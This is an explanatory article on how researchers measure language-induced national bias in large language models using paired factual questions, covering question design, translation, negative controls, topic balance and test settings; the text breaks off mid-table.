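# Measuring language-induced national bias in large language models with paired factual questions

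## What language-induced national bias is and how paired questions reveal it

Language-induced national bias is the tendency of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer with one country's facts because of the language of the question. Researchers measure it with paired questions, asking a model the same question in two or more languages and comparing the answers to each question. For example, in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked five models "What is your country's name?" in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. A language model has no country, so no answer is correct in the ordinary sense, but Kim and Kim matched each language to a country and recorded all four countries as answers in every language.

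| Question | South Korea | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 당신 국가의 이름은 무엇인가요? | 대한민국 | 중국 | 일본 | 미국 |
| 您的国家名称是什么? | 韩国 | 中国 | 日本 | 美国 |
| あなたの国の名前は何ですか? | 大韓民国 | 中華人民共和国 | 日本国 | 米国 |
| What is your country's name? | Republic of Korea | China | Japan | United States |

Each entry under a country is a reference answer, which the evaluator records in advance as correct for that country. The query language is the language of the question, and the query country is the country the evaluator assigns to that language, such as Japan for Japanese. The evaluator also assigns the model a home country, based on its developer or its main training language.

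Suppose Qwen1.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, receives the question in Japanese. The response "Japan" matches the query country, and "China" matches the home country. "United States" matches neither and may indicate a default to some third country, while "I am an AI and have no country" is a non-answer. If Qwen1.5 receives the question in Chinese instead, the query country and the home country are both China, so the response "China" could reflect either one.

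Two countries can also share an answer by chance. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a collision. Its example is the legal drinking age, which is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. If a model answers "21" to the question in Indonesian, we can't tell whether it is giving the Indonesian rule or the American one.

One response is weak evidence of language-induced bias, because a model that answers "Japan" in Japanese might answer "Japan" in every language. Only the other three versions of the question can rule that out. If Qwen1.5 names South Korea in Korean, China in Chinese, Japan in Japanese and the United States in English, its answers follow the query language. If it names China all four times, they follow the model's home country. Real models produce a mixture of these patterns, so evaluators ask many questions and calculate rates.

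Kim and Kim define model bias as a model's tendency to give answers that fit its primary training language, as when a Korean model gives South Korea's answer to a question in English. They define inference bias as a model's tendency to adapt its answer to the query language, as when the same Korean model gives China's answer to a question in Chinese. "Inference" here means the stage at which a finished model produces responses, not reasoning. The model bias rate is the share of responses that match the home country's answer, and the inference bias rate is the share that match the query country's answer.

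Both definitions refer to causes, but the test measures only matches, and every match depends on which countries the evaluator chooses. That choice is often debatable. French, for example, is an official language of 29 countries, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out. Kim and Kim pair English with the United States, whereas *FIBER* (Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) leaves English out of its bias scores because so many regions use it. The choice of a model's home country is even more debatable. Kim and Kim inferred home countries from the developers' nationality and the intended users. They concede that this mapping is imprecise, because a model for the Japanese market need not have a Japanese outlook, and Qwen and Llama are general-purpose products.

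### Accuracy gaps, inconsistency and national shift

Models can behave differently across languages without any national bias, often because they are more accurate in some languages than in others. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked several models which country the Saudi artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from. The models answered correctly in Arabic but failed in English, Hindi and Swahili. The right answer is the same in every language, so these are failures of recall.

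The errors in that study have a national pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues matched each of 13 languages to a country. Llama-3-70B's average error rate was 2.4% when the question was in the language of the correct country and 9.9% when it was in another language. This gap could come from better recall or from bias. The model may recall more about Saudi Arabia in Arabic, or it may lean towards answering "Saudi Arabia" whenever the question is in Arabic, which would produce correct answers about Saudi artists even if it didn't know where they were from. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to read the wrong answers and check, for instance, whether the model also answers "Saudi Arabia" to an Arabic question about a city in Nepal.

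Accuracy gaps persist in recent models, though English is no longer always the stronger language. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice exam questions from 86 countries, in the original languages and in English translation. GPT-5.5 averaged 77.5% in the original languages and 71.3% in English. The small open model Llama 3.1-8B did better in English, averaging 47.0% compared with 34.7% in the original languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same everyday questions in six languages. Many did better in some languages than in others, even where their training data covered the language.

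Romanou and colleagues also separated region-agnostic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, from region-conditional questions, whose answers vary by country. Physics questions are usually of the first kind, and questions about speed limits or voting ages are of the second. When they looked for knowledge that models lack, they left out the region-conditional questions because a model may get those wrong by applying another country's rules. A test of national bias needs to detect that error, but an accuracy score doesn't distinguish it from any other wrong answer.

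Their figures for Claude Opus 4.7 show how hard it is to recover the behaviour afterwards. With translation into English, the model lost one point on region-agnostic questions and about eight on region-conditional ones. The translation may have removed the clue to which country's law the question meant, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because the model also lost about six points on questions about local culture and history whose answers do not vary by country.

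In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) define cross-lingual consistency as whether equivalent questions in different languages produce the same factual answer, and they value it independently of correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer in six languages is therefore perfectly consistent. A model can also be inconsistent without its answers leaning towards any country.

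*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to answer yes or no on the same Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral on only 50%. Mistral answered yes on 17% of the votes in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Switzerland has all four as national languages, so the differences between languages do not correspond to a choice between countries.

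Factual questions can produce the same sort of scatter. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, sampled repeated answers from four open models in six languages and compared the answer frequencies using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two languages produce the same mix of answers and grows as the mixes diverge. The average distance was 0.13 for capitals and about 0.40 for occupations and cities of origin. This distance measures how much the answers differ between languages, but not whether they moved towards the country of the query language. For occupations, it is also unclear what moving towards Bulgaria would mean.

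National shift occurs when a model's answers move toward a country associated with the language of the question, and paired questions are meant to detect it. In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) found an early example in mBERT, a model trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. They had it complete the sentence "X was created in ___" for many things, in several languages. Its most frequent completion was Germany in German (217 times), Italy in Italian (167) and the Netherlands in Dutch (172). The pattern did not hold in English, where the most frequent completion was Japan (170). The same model completed "X has the position of ___" most often with "bishop" in English and "mayor" in Dutch. Those answers also differ by language, but the difference has no connection to a country.

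In the mBERT example, a shift produces errors because the place where something was created does not depend on who asks. Munis and colleagues describe another such case, in which the models they examined were asked about Canada's official languages, English and French. When the prompt was in Italian or Turkish, the models gave higher probability to answers associated with that language. Other questions have answers that depend on a country they don't name, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" from the test set of Mor-Lan and colleagues. For such questions, a response that follows the query language may be exactly what the user wanted, so an evaluator can measure the shift without yet deciding whether it is a fault.

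Such questions also let an evaluator distinguish between a fact the model hasn't learned and one it has learned but doesn't select. A model may have learned the Indonesian rule on some matter and still give the American one when asked in Indonesian. The evaluator can check whether it has learned the Indonesian rule by repeating the question with the country named, which is called a named-country control.

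### The study by Kim and Kim

Kim and Kim designed their study to compare the influence of the query language with that of the model's origin. They wrote 70 factual questions in Korean, drawing on Wikipedia-style entries about politics, economics, society, geography and military affairs. One asks for Article 1 of "your country's" constitution. Another asks for its international dialling code, with the reference answers +82 for South Korea, +86 for China, +81 for Japan and +1 for the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4o translated the questions into Chinese, Japanese and English, bringing the total to 280 items, and Kim and Kim checked the translations by hand.

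They describe these as questions with a single verifiable answer, but each has one answer per country, and the questions don't specify which country is meant. A change of answer between languages can therefore reflect a change in the country the model assumes, whereas for a question about the boiling point of water it could only be an error.

Four of the models were small and open, each with an assigned home country: Bllossom 8B for South Korea, Qwen1.5 7B for China, Rakuten 7B for Japan and Llama 3 8B for the United States. In four of the sixteen combinations of model and query language, such as Rakuten in Japanese, the home country and the query country are the same, so the two biases predict the same answer. In the other twelve, the two biases can be told apart, at least on questions without a collision. Kim and Kim added GPT-4, which they described as multilingual but centred on English,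 as a broader comparison. All five models are now old, so the study is more useful today as an example of the method than as a description of current systems.

A second part of the study left settled facts behind. It covered four East Asian disputes:

- the Northeast Project, which concerns Chinese claims over ancient Korean kingdoms
- the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima
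- the "comfort women", Korean women whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War
- the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which both China and Japan claim

Kim and Kim put each dispute in four formats (an open question, a request to judge as a historian or in some other role, a true-or-false statement and a forced choice) and in four languages. This makes 64 items, but only 16 before translation, and Kim and Kim acknowledge that the scope is narrow. The reference answers are national positions. Human raters did all the judging because a judge model might have its own bias.

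### Where the idea came from

The idea also developed through work on disputed territory. *This Land is Your, My Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2024) presented BorderLines, a dataset covering 251 territories. The paper's first version, from May 2023, opened with the Spratly Islands, which a model might assign to different countries depending on whether the question was in Chinese, Tagalog or Vietnamese. Li and colleagues called this "geopolitical bias". Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) had already used that phrase with another meaning in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, so Kim and Kim's narrower term "inference bias" is safer.

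Kim and Kim used facts that nobody disputes and added a home country for each model. If a model names a different owner of the Spratlys in each language, the cause may be conflicting claims in its training texts. Japan's dialling code is not disputed, so when the answer to such a question changes with the language, the model has either answered for a different country or made a mistake. The reference answers help to show which.

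Munis and colleagues later applied the idea to questions about named subjects, such as Canada's languages. They ranked candidate answers by the probability a model gives each one, instead of reading its responses. Mor-Lan and colleagues kept open-ended responses but dropped the words "your country", so the query language was the only clue to the place.

### The order of work

All these designs follow much the same steps, and an early mistake affects the final figures. The evaluator writes questions whose answers differ between countries, translates them so that every version asks the same thing, and prepares a reference answer for each country on each question. A person or a language model (the judge model) then compares the responses with those references, and the evaluator calculates the bias rates. With 70 questions per language, one response moves a rate by about 1.4 percentage points,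 so the evaluator must also estimate how much of a difference between two rates could be due to chance.

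## Writing questions whose answer depends on the country

A test for national shift needs questions whose answers differ between countries. Kim and Kim asked about "your country", while Mor-Lan and colleagues named no country in their test set, LocQA. Munis and colleagues asked about third countries such as Canada. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked about inventions that more than one nation claims. A change in the answer between query languages means something different for each kind of question.

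| Example | Country in the question | What a change of answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| What is your country's international dialling code? | The model's own, though it has none | Which country the model answers for |
| What is the national emergency phone number? | None | Which country the model assumes the user means |
| What are the official languages of Canada? | A third country | An error, possibly towards the query country |
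| Who invented the radio? | None, but several nations claim the credit | Whose claim the model brings forward |

### "Your country" or no country

Kim and Kim put "your country's" into their prompts to tie each answer to a national context. Their Korean draft of the first question reads "What is the country's name?", and the final version adds "your". The addition makes the question easier to understand, but it presupposes that the model has a country. On questions about national identity, GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI without a country and so could not answer. Kim and Kim interpret this as an attempt at neutrality. It is also the correct reply to a question with a false premise, and it does not show which country's facts the model would otherwise have used.

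The phrase causes a less visible problem when the model does answer. A model that replies "Japan" in Japanese may be playing the part of a Japanese speaker, because only a person with a nationality could answer the question as worded. A model can answer "What is the national currency?" without playing a part.

For this reason, Mor-Lan and colleagues told their question writers and translators to address a language model, not a human. Their guidelines rule out "your country" and "our country", which imply a human respondent or a specific place. LocQA's questions use "the" or "national" instead, as in "How many seats are there in the parliament?"

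Two LocQA questions still contain a possessive: "What is my international telephone country code?" and "What is my time zone?" The word "my" refers to the user's country, which the model doesn't know. One model answered the Korean version of the first question by explaining that the code depends on the user's location, then listing the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. This reply is reasonable but hard to assign to a single country.

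When a prompt doesn't name a country, chatbots often compare several countries or answer in general terms. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", in English and Chinese. They removed country names, the names of statutes and agencies, and local terms. When the four models from American developers received the English prompts with no further instruction, 29% of their responses relied on American rules, 35% compared several countries, and 35% stayed general.

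Wang and Suresh then told the models to give only their best answer. American answers from the same four models rose to 70%. Across all seven models in the study, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules.

Such an instruction gives the evaluator more responses to count, but it may also lead the model to make choices it otherwise wouldn't. Among the four American models, answers in English about a country other than the United States or China rose from under 1% to 21% with the instruction. Kim and Kim's prompts similarly told models to answer directly without elaborating or asking anything back, so their rates describe models pushed to commit to an answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues sent the question alone in their main test, which is closer to what an ordinary user does.

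Wang and Suresh's prompts are also phrases rather than questions, so they have no reference answers. An annotator had to decide which country's institutions each response described. That method suits a study of which legal system a model assumes, but calculating a bias rate by matching responses to reference answers requires questions with short, checkable answers.

The evaluator has to remove accidental clues to the country so that language is the only one left. These clues can be slight. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), for example, a user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French retailer, or writes a phone number in the French format. The study compares such conversations with ones that contain no cue and ones in which the user states their country, as in "I am from France". The version that states the country can also serve as a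 named-country control.

### Third countries and disputed credit

Naming a third country, as in the question about Canada's languages, avoids both the false premise and the ambiguity. Munis and colleagues wrote each item both as a question and as an unfinished sentence ("The official language(s) of Canada is/are") because models may perform differently on the two forms.

They also listed in advance the answers that would indicate bias. For questions about where a site is, the Italian list has eight names, including Rome, Venice and Sicily, and the Turkish list has three: Ankara, Istanbul and Turkey. The evaluator has to choose the subjects just as carefully. Italian is an official language of Switzerland, so a model that ranks Italian highly for Switzerland may be right.

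Questions that name the country measure how far the language interferes with the recall of a fact, not which country a model assumes when the user names none. A model might apply Italian law to every legal question in Italian that names no country, yet make no mistakes when the question names Canada, so the evaluator can't substitute one measurement for the other.

A question that names a country still can't detect national shift if all its answer options come from that country. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, asked multiple-choice questions in seven languages about nine countries. For questions about the location of a monument or national park, they drew the three wrong options from other regions of the same country. A model that leans towards Japan when asked in Japanese has no Japanese option to choose in a question about India. The test does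 serve its purpose, which was to measure whether the model knows the fact in each language.

When a fact is disputed, the evaluator checks which claim the model mentions. Guey and colleagues asked about 21 inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. They assigned each claimant the main language of the nation associated with the claim, regardless of the claimant's biography. They assigned English to Nikola Tesla, who was of Serbian origin, because his claim to the radio is mainly American. Antonio Meucci was assigned Italian for the telephone, although he worked in the United States.

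The questions took an open form ("Who invented X?") and a contrastive form that named two claimants in varying order. In the open form, 11.2% of responses presented one claimant as settled fact and mentioned no rival, compared with 3.1% in the contrastive form. Asking in a claimant's language tripled the odds that the model would name that person in the open form, but raised them by only 80% across both forms combined. Most responses repeat a name that appears in the question, whatever the language, so the open form is the more sensitive test.

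For territorial disputes, Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in BorderLines, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of A) Spain or B) Morocco?" This format makes the responses easy to sort, but the options don't include "this is disputed", which pushes a model to take a side even if it would otherwise have described both claims.

### Which questions to admit

Mor-Lan and colleagues started with about a dozen example questions. Each was easy to translate and had a well-defined answer that depends on the place and changes little over time. Bilingual annotators then proposed more questions. The final set has 44 questions in 12 languages, with answers for 49 combinations of language and country.

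The same conditions can be used to screen any set of country questions. Here they are applied to five candidate questions for the four countries that Kim and Kim compared.

| Question | One clear answer per country | Answers differ | Stable | Easy to translate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International dialling code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Article 1 of the constitution | Yes, but long | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Pass, if limited to the opening sentence |
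| Current leader | No | Yes | No | No, "leader" is vague | Fail |
| Legal drinking age | Only if the question is about buying alcohol | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Pass after rewording |
| First president | No, Japan has never had one | Yes, where there is one | Yes | Not into Chinese | Fail |

A country's dialling code makes a nearly ideal question because the answer is a short number that looks the same in every language, and a wrong answer usually identifies a particular country.

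Article 1 of the constitution differs clearly from country to country. South Korea's declares a democratic republic, China's refers to the leadership of the working class, Japan's makes the emperor the symbol of the state, and the American one gives legislative power to Congress. But the American article has ten sections, and Kim and Kim's reference answer covers only its opening words. They also limited responses to 50 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so a model that began to recite the article could run out of space. Asking for the opening sentence solves most of these problems.

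Kim and Kim included a question about each country's current leader. South Korea elected a new president in June 2025, the month their paper appeared, so the reference answer soon went out of date. A model may also give the name that was correct when its training data ended, which the evaluator would then count as a mismatch. "Leader" is also unclear, since Japan has both an emperor and a prime minister. Asking "Who was the head of government on 1 January 2020?" avoids both problems. Borders change too, so Li and colleagues made versions of BorderLines that stop at a model's training cutoff.

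A question about the drinking age needs more precise wording because China restricts the sale of alcohol to minors but sets no minimum age for drinking it. The question "What is the minimum age for buying alcohol?" has a different answer in each of the four countries.

The first president is a harder case. Mor-Lan and colleagues accept "not applicable" as an answer, provided it is clear that a country has none. This suits their purpose of detecting American defaults, because a model that answers "George Washington" in Japanese has plainly used the American answer, but it works badly for an inference bias rate. The question has no valid answer for Japan, so to match Japan the model would have to correct the question by replying that Japan has never had a president. In Chinese, the wording also gives the model a hint about the country, because the president of the People's Republic is called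 主席 and most foreign presidents are called 总统.

These results hold only for these four countries. If the evaluator adds Canada, the dialling code won't distinguish it from the United States, because both use +1. The drinking age doesn't distinguish Indonesia from the United States, and a question about Article 1 of the constitution doesn't work for the United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution. Whenever the list of countries changes, the evaluator has to test the questions again.

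Questions with few possible answers produce the most collisions. LocQA's law questions include yes-or-no questions such as whether pepper spray is illegal and whether people can be fined for jaywalking. In the languages other than English, the local answer to a law question matched the American one 54% of the time on average, compared with 10% for questions about the state and country, such as the currency or the national anthem.

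Questions about units of measurement can also have the same answer in several countries. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* uses them because a country's units are standardised, which satisfies the tests for clarity and stability. But South Korea, China and Japan all measure temperature in Celsius, so a question about temperature can distinguish the United States from those three but can't distinguish them from one another. A question about currency distinguishes all four. Any large set of questions will still have some shared answers, and the evaluator has to correct for them when calculating the rates.

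### Keeping settled and disputed facts apart

Checking whether each country accepts the other's answer is a practical way to distinguish questions whose answer depends on the country from questions the countries dispute. Japan and South Korea accept each other's dialling codes, since each code is correct for its own country. But each government rejects the other's claim to the islets called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese, since the claims can't both be right.

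If a single rate combines cases where a model answered for another country with cases where it changed sides in a dispute, readers cannot tell the two apart. Kim and Kim reported the two parts of their study separately.

Questions that look uncontroversial can also have disputed answers. For China, the answer to "How many provinces does your country have?" is disputed because the Chinese government counts Taiwan as a province. The evaluator can look for such cases by asking whether any other government would reject the reference answer.

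A disputed territory can still have settled facts. BorderLines records one known controller for 161 of its 251 territories. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, although most countries recognise it as part of Ukraine. "Is Crimea a territory of Ukraine or Russia?" could be about either control or legal ownership, so a model might answer about one in Russian and the other in Ukrainian without contradicting itself. An evaluator can look up the answers to "Which country currently administers Crimea?" and "Which country does the UN General Assembly recognise as the owner of Crimea?"

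A written rule for selecting disputes guards against picking only those likely to show an effect. Guey and colleagues set their rule before collecting data but did not register it publicly. Each dispute had to fit the form "who invented or discovered it", involve claimants from at least two nations, and have at least one peer-reviewed source for the competing claims. Li and colleagues included only current land disputes between at least two countries. Neither rule makes the selection neutral. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that the inventions in their set are mostly Western, and only one of their disputes has a main claimant from China.

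### Why a set needs a negative control

A negative control is a question on which the query language should not favour any country. If the responses still differ between languages, the cause must be something other than national bias, such as a faulty translation, a model that writes fuller answers in one language, or a judge that recognises names more easily in one script. Without a control, the evaluator doesn't know how large a difference the procedure can produce by itself.

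Guey and colleagues used a question about who invented magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as a control. The main claimants, Raymond Damadian, Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield, all have English as their assigned language, so no two languages favour rival claimants. They report that language had little or no effect on this item and conclude that the control worked.

In the full results, models named all three men slightly more often in English than in the other languages, Damadian and Mansfield by 4 percentage points and Lauterbur by 2. For Mansfield, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These differences are far smaller than the 37 points that Alexander Popov gained as inventor of the radio when the question was in Russian, but they are not negligible next to the 6 points that Meucci gained in Italian. The control therefore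 supports the large effects but leaves the small ones in doubt.

MRI was also an imperfect control. All three claimants count as English, so a general tendency to favour English-language figures when answering in English would raise the numbers for all three, and that tendency is itself a kind of language effect. And all the MRI responses concern one invention, however many the researchers collected. Several controls on different subjects would give a better idea of the background variation.

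Other studies contain questions that could serve this purpose. Munis and colleagues included the atomic numbers and chemical symbols of 30 elements. These answers aren't specific to Italy or Turkey, so differences between languages would point to poor translation or weaker recall. LocQA has questions about language, such as "What is the first letter of the alphabet?" The answer is the same in all Spanish-speaking countries, so it can't favour Mexico over Spain. LocQA also measures how unevenly responses represent countries that share a language, with zero meaning no distortion. The language questions scored 0.05 on this measure, and those about leisure and culture scored 0.69.

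An extra query language can also serve as a control. Guey and colleagues asked about each dispute in languages with no claimant, such as Danish for the invention of the radio. If models named Popov more often in every language except English, the explanation would not be specific to Russian. Li and colleagues added English to the claimants' languages for every territory. English works as a control for Ceuta, which Spain and Morocco claim, but not for the Falkland Islands, where it is one claimant's language.

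### Balancing the topics

The percentages in Kim and Kim's topic tables imply the following numbers of questions:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Politics | 18 |
| Society | 17 |
| Economics | 14 |
| Overview | 9 |
| Geography | 7 |
| Other | 3 |
| Military | 2 |

Politics, society and economics make up 49 of the 70 questions, so they largely determine the overall rates. Only two questions are about the military, so a rate for that topic can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Kim and Kim describe military questions as highly variable, but high variability is almost unavoidable with so few questions.

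The choice of topics can change the result a great deal. When asked in Japanese, Llama 3 matched Japan's answer on 46% of all the questions, but on 78% of the politics questions (14 of 18) and none of the 17 society questions. On 15 of those 17, it matched neither Japan's answer nor the United States', so it may have lacked the facts. The zero for society therefore doesn't show that Japanese had no influence on the model.

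There are larger differences between topics in other studies. Munis and colleagues score bias from 0 to 1, and four topics score between 0.86 and 0.93: official languages, the languages of multilingual celebrities, the original languages of books, and capital cities. The other nine topics range from 0.02 to 0.52. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which measures the share of the listed Italian or Turkish answers that reach a model's top ten. The list for capital cities would naturally have one entry, Rome or Ankara, so a full score requires only one answer in the top ten. For the locations of sites, a full score would require all eight Italian places.

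Tanwar and colleagues used the same topics for every country: wars, leaders, monuments and national parks. This matters because some topics are much harder than others. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 58% on the monument questions and 29% on those about leaders' birth years. If the questions about India had been mostly about leaders and those about Spain mostly about monuments, the model would have seemed to know Spain better.

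Paired questions remove this problem from comparisons between languages, since every language gets the same set, but not from the overall rate. To correct the overall rate, the evaluator can write the same number of questions for each topic or, with an existing set, calculate a rate for each topic and average those rates with equal weight. For Qwen1.5 in English, averaging this way would lower the share of responses that match the American answer from 56% to 47%. It would also give Kim and Kim's two military questions as much weight as their eighteen on politics, so it is better to merge or drop very small topics first.

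## Translating the questions and running the test

The versions of a paired question should differ only in language. A translation can break this rule by changing what the question asks or by adding a word that points to one country. The test can also break it, for instance if the instructions are stricter or the model has less room to answer in one language.

### Three translation procedures

Kim and Kim used the quickest procedure, translating their Korean questions with GPT-4o and checking the results by hand. A manual check catches wrong terms and missing words, such as a lost "your". Small shifts in meaning are easier to miss, and the instructions that accompany all 70 questions contain two minor ones. The Korean instructions tell the model not to 반문, or reply with another question. The Chinese version uses 质疑, which means to doubt or challenge, so it may discourage a model from objecting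 that it has no country. The Japanese version marks the place for the answer with 答弁, a word for formal replies in parliament or in court. The ordinary Korean word for a reply, 답변, comes from the same Chinese characters, which probably explains the choice.

Li and colleagues had 251 territories and 49 languages, so they needed a more automatic method. They used Google Translate to translate the sentence "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?" once into each language, translated all the names separately, and then inserted the names into the sentence. This keeps the wording constant, whereas translating each question whole may turn "territory" into "land" in one question and "region" in another. Translation systems can also have their own geopolitical bias, which is less likely to affect a sentence that names no countries.

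The names can still cause problems. In less widely used languages, Google Translate sometimes copied or transliterated the English name instead of translating it. A name can also favour one claimant, as with Islas Malvinas, the Spanish name for the Falkland Islands. A name inserted into a sentence may also have the wrong grammatical ending. The Russian for "territory of Ukraine" needs the form Украины, but a list of country names will have Украина. Li and colleagues accept such errors on the grounds that models generally cope with them. Guey and colleagues avoided them by putting each name into the form its sentence required and checking the grammar of all 1,380 prompts.

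Mor-Lan and colleagues relied on 16 bilingual annotators, had a second annotator independently check every translation and answer, and settled the remaining disagreements themselves. This is the slowest of the three procedures, but it let them require LocQA's translators to go against normal practice and avoid the word local people would use if that word identified the country.

Whatever the procedure, it helps to look for changes of meaning before seeing any responses, because an evaluator who checks only the questions with surprising results will find translation errors mostly in those questions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) did this advance check for the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social scale. They compared the official Spanish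 version with the English one and flagged ten statements whose meaning differed. When they recalculated the differences between the models' English and Spanish scores without those ten, none of the differences they had judged robust changed direction.

### Words that give the country away

One of LocQA's questions asks how many seats there are in the parliament. The guidelines require the Hebrew version to use פרלמנט, the general word for a parliament, instead of כנסת (Knesset), which Israelis would normally use but which refers only to Israel's parliament. If the question named the Knesset, a model could answer "120" without assuming that the user is Israeli.

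The rule has a drawback. Because Hebrew speakers call their own parliament the "Knesset", the general word may suggest a foreign parliament and push the model away from the Israeli answer. The guidelines allow a more natural phrase only if it keeps the question ambiguous. For example, if people in one country call their independence day "liberation day", the translator may use that phrase as long as it also fits other countries' independence days.

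The LocQA question "When was the constitution signed?" poses a similar problem in German. Germany's constitution is called the Grundgesetz, so using that word would reveal the country. The general word, Verfassung, isn't perfectly neutral either, because it is part of the names of the Austrian and Swiss constitutions but not the German one. A question about university entrance examinations has to avoid the everyday names 수능 in Korean and 高考 in Chinese, which bring to mind the South Korean and mainland Chinese exams. Spelling out "university entrance examination" in full avoids implying a country.

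Asking a question with both the local word and the generic one can be useful. The local-word version works much like a named-country control. If a model gives the right number for the Knesset but the size of the US Congress for "the parliament", it can produce the Israeli figure, but the generic wording did not elicit it.

Dialect can also be a clue. A driving licence is usually a *carné de conducir* in Spain and a *licencia de conducir* in much of Latin America. Mor-Lan and colleagues told translators to prefer the more official term and, if the terms were equally official, the one from the most populous country. This rule could contribute slightly to their finding that answers over-represent countries with large populations, though few of their questions seem to depend on regional vocabulary.

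### Which countries a language stands for

Calculating an inference bias rate requires a query country, but most large languages are spoken in several countries. LocQA includes countries with at least a million native speakers of a language. This gives 20 countries for Spanish, seven each for English and French, three for German, and two for Korean (North and South Korea). Only Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have a single country. For Chinese, the list includes China and Singapore but omits Taiwan.

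The evaluator can assign one country to the language, accept answers from a set of countries, or leave the language out of the rate. This choice can reverse a result. For example, if a model answers "911" when asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, the answer is correct for Mexico and the United States but wrong for Spain, which uses 112.

| Countries assigned to Spanish | How "911" counts |
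|---|---|
| Spain | No match |
| Mexico | Match |
| All 20 countries in LocQA | Match |
| None (Spanish left out) | Not counted |

Assigning one country to each language keeps the formula simple and works well for Japanese. For Spanish, it treats a correct answer for either Mexico or Spain as an error. It can also make an effect of the language look like a bias toward a country. Guey and colleagues assigned German to Jost Bürgi, a clockmaker with a claim to the invention of logarithms. Models named him more often in German, but this doesn't show a bias toward Germany because Bürgi was Swiss.

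Accepting a set of countries is fairer to the user, who could be in any of them. But a Spanish response then has 20 chances to match and a Japanese response only one, so their match rates aren't comparable without a correction. LocQA's Spanish set also includes the United States, which has many Spanish speakers, so "911" would count as a local answer even if the model had defaulted to American facts.

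Leaving a language out avoids an arbitrary choice, but English is the language most likely to be left out, and users everywhere would want a result for it. English can still serve as a comparison, as it does in BorderLines. For each response, the evaluator should record every country whose answer it matches, not just whether it matches the query country's answer, so that anyone can recalculate the rate under a different assignment.

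The script may matter too. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 about Taiwan in both simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and traditional characters, which Taiwan uses. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 assigned the island to the Republic of China (Taiwan's government) in both scripts. When they told it to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it chose the People's Republic of China in simplified characters and the Republic of China in traditional ones. Describing the query language only as "Chinese" is therefore too vague.

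### What to keep the same between languages

Each of these settings can create a difference between languages that looks like national bias.

| Setting | What can happen if it varies |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A stricter order to answer directly brings more definite answers in one language |
| Response format | Multiple-choice options rule out answers that an open question allows |
| Sampling temperature | Answers vary more from one attempt to the next in one language |
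| Token limit | Answers break off sooner in one language |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | It may mention a country, or be in another language |
| Tools and web search | A search in Japanese finds mostly Japanese pages, so the answer reflects the search results |
| User location | The model may follow the location and not the language |

The tests in every language should also use the same model version and run at about the same time, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the exact version and the time for every response. They also sent each statement separately, with no conversation history. In a shared conversation, a model that has just given Japan's currency may keep giving answers about Japan.

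A chatbot app may add a system prompt, a search tool and the user's approximate location, which may change the answers. The easiest way to control these is to send the questions through the provider's programming interface, so that the results describe the model on its own.

Some settings have different effects in different languages. A limit of 50 tokens, for example, allows less text in some languages than in others, because models split some scripts into more tokens. The limit should be high enough to fit the longest reference answer in every language.

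Instructions are harder to keep constant. If the evaluator translates them, their meaning can change, as it did in Kim and Kim's Chinese version. Li and colleagues kept the instructions in English and changed only the language of the question. This avoids the translation problem, but it puts English in every prompt, which may influence the answer. An evaluator can avoid both problems by sending the question without instructions.

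Models that have not been trained to follow instructions need examples of what an answer looks like, and those examples can themselves introduce a national bias. When Mor-Lan and colleagues tested such models, they translated three examples whose answers do not vary by country: the sum of two and two, the largest ocean, and the planet nearest the Sun.

### What the run settings cost

| Study | Responses per prompt | Temperature | Token limit | Instructions |
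|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 1 | 0.1 | 50 | Answer briefly, without elaborating or asking back |
| Guey and colleagues | 5 | 0.7 | 1,500 (3,000 for one model) | None |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | Choose one of four numbered options |

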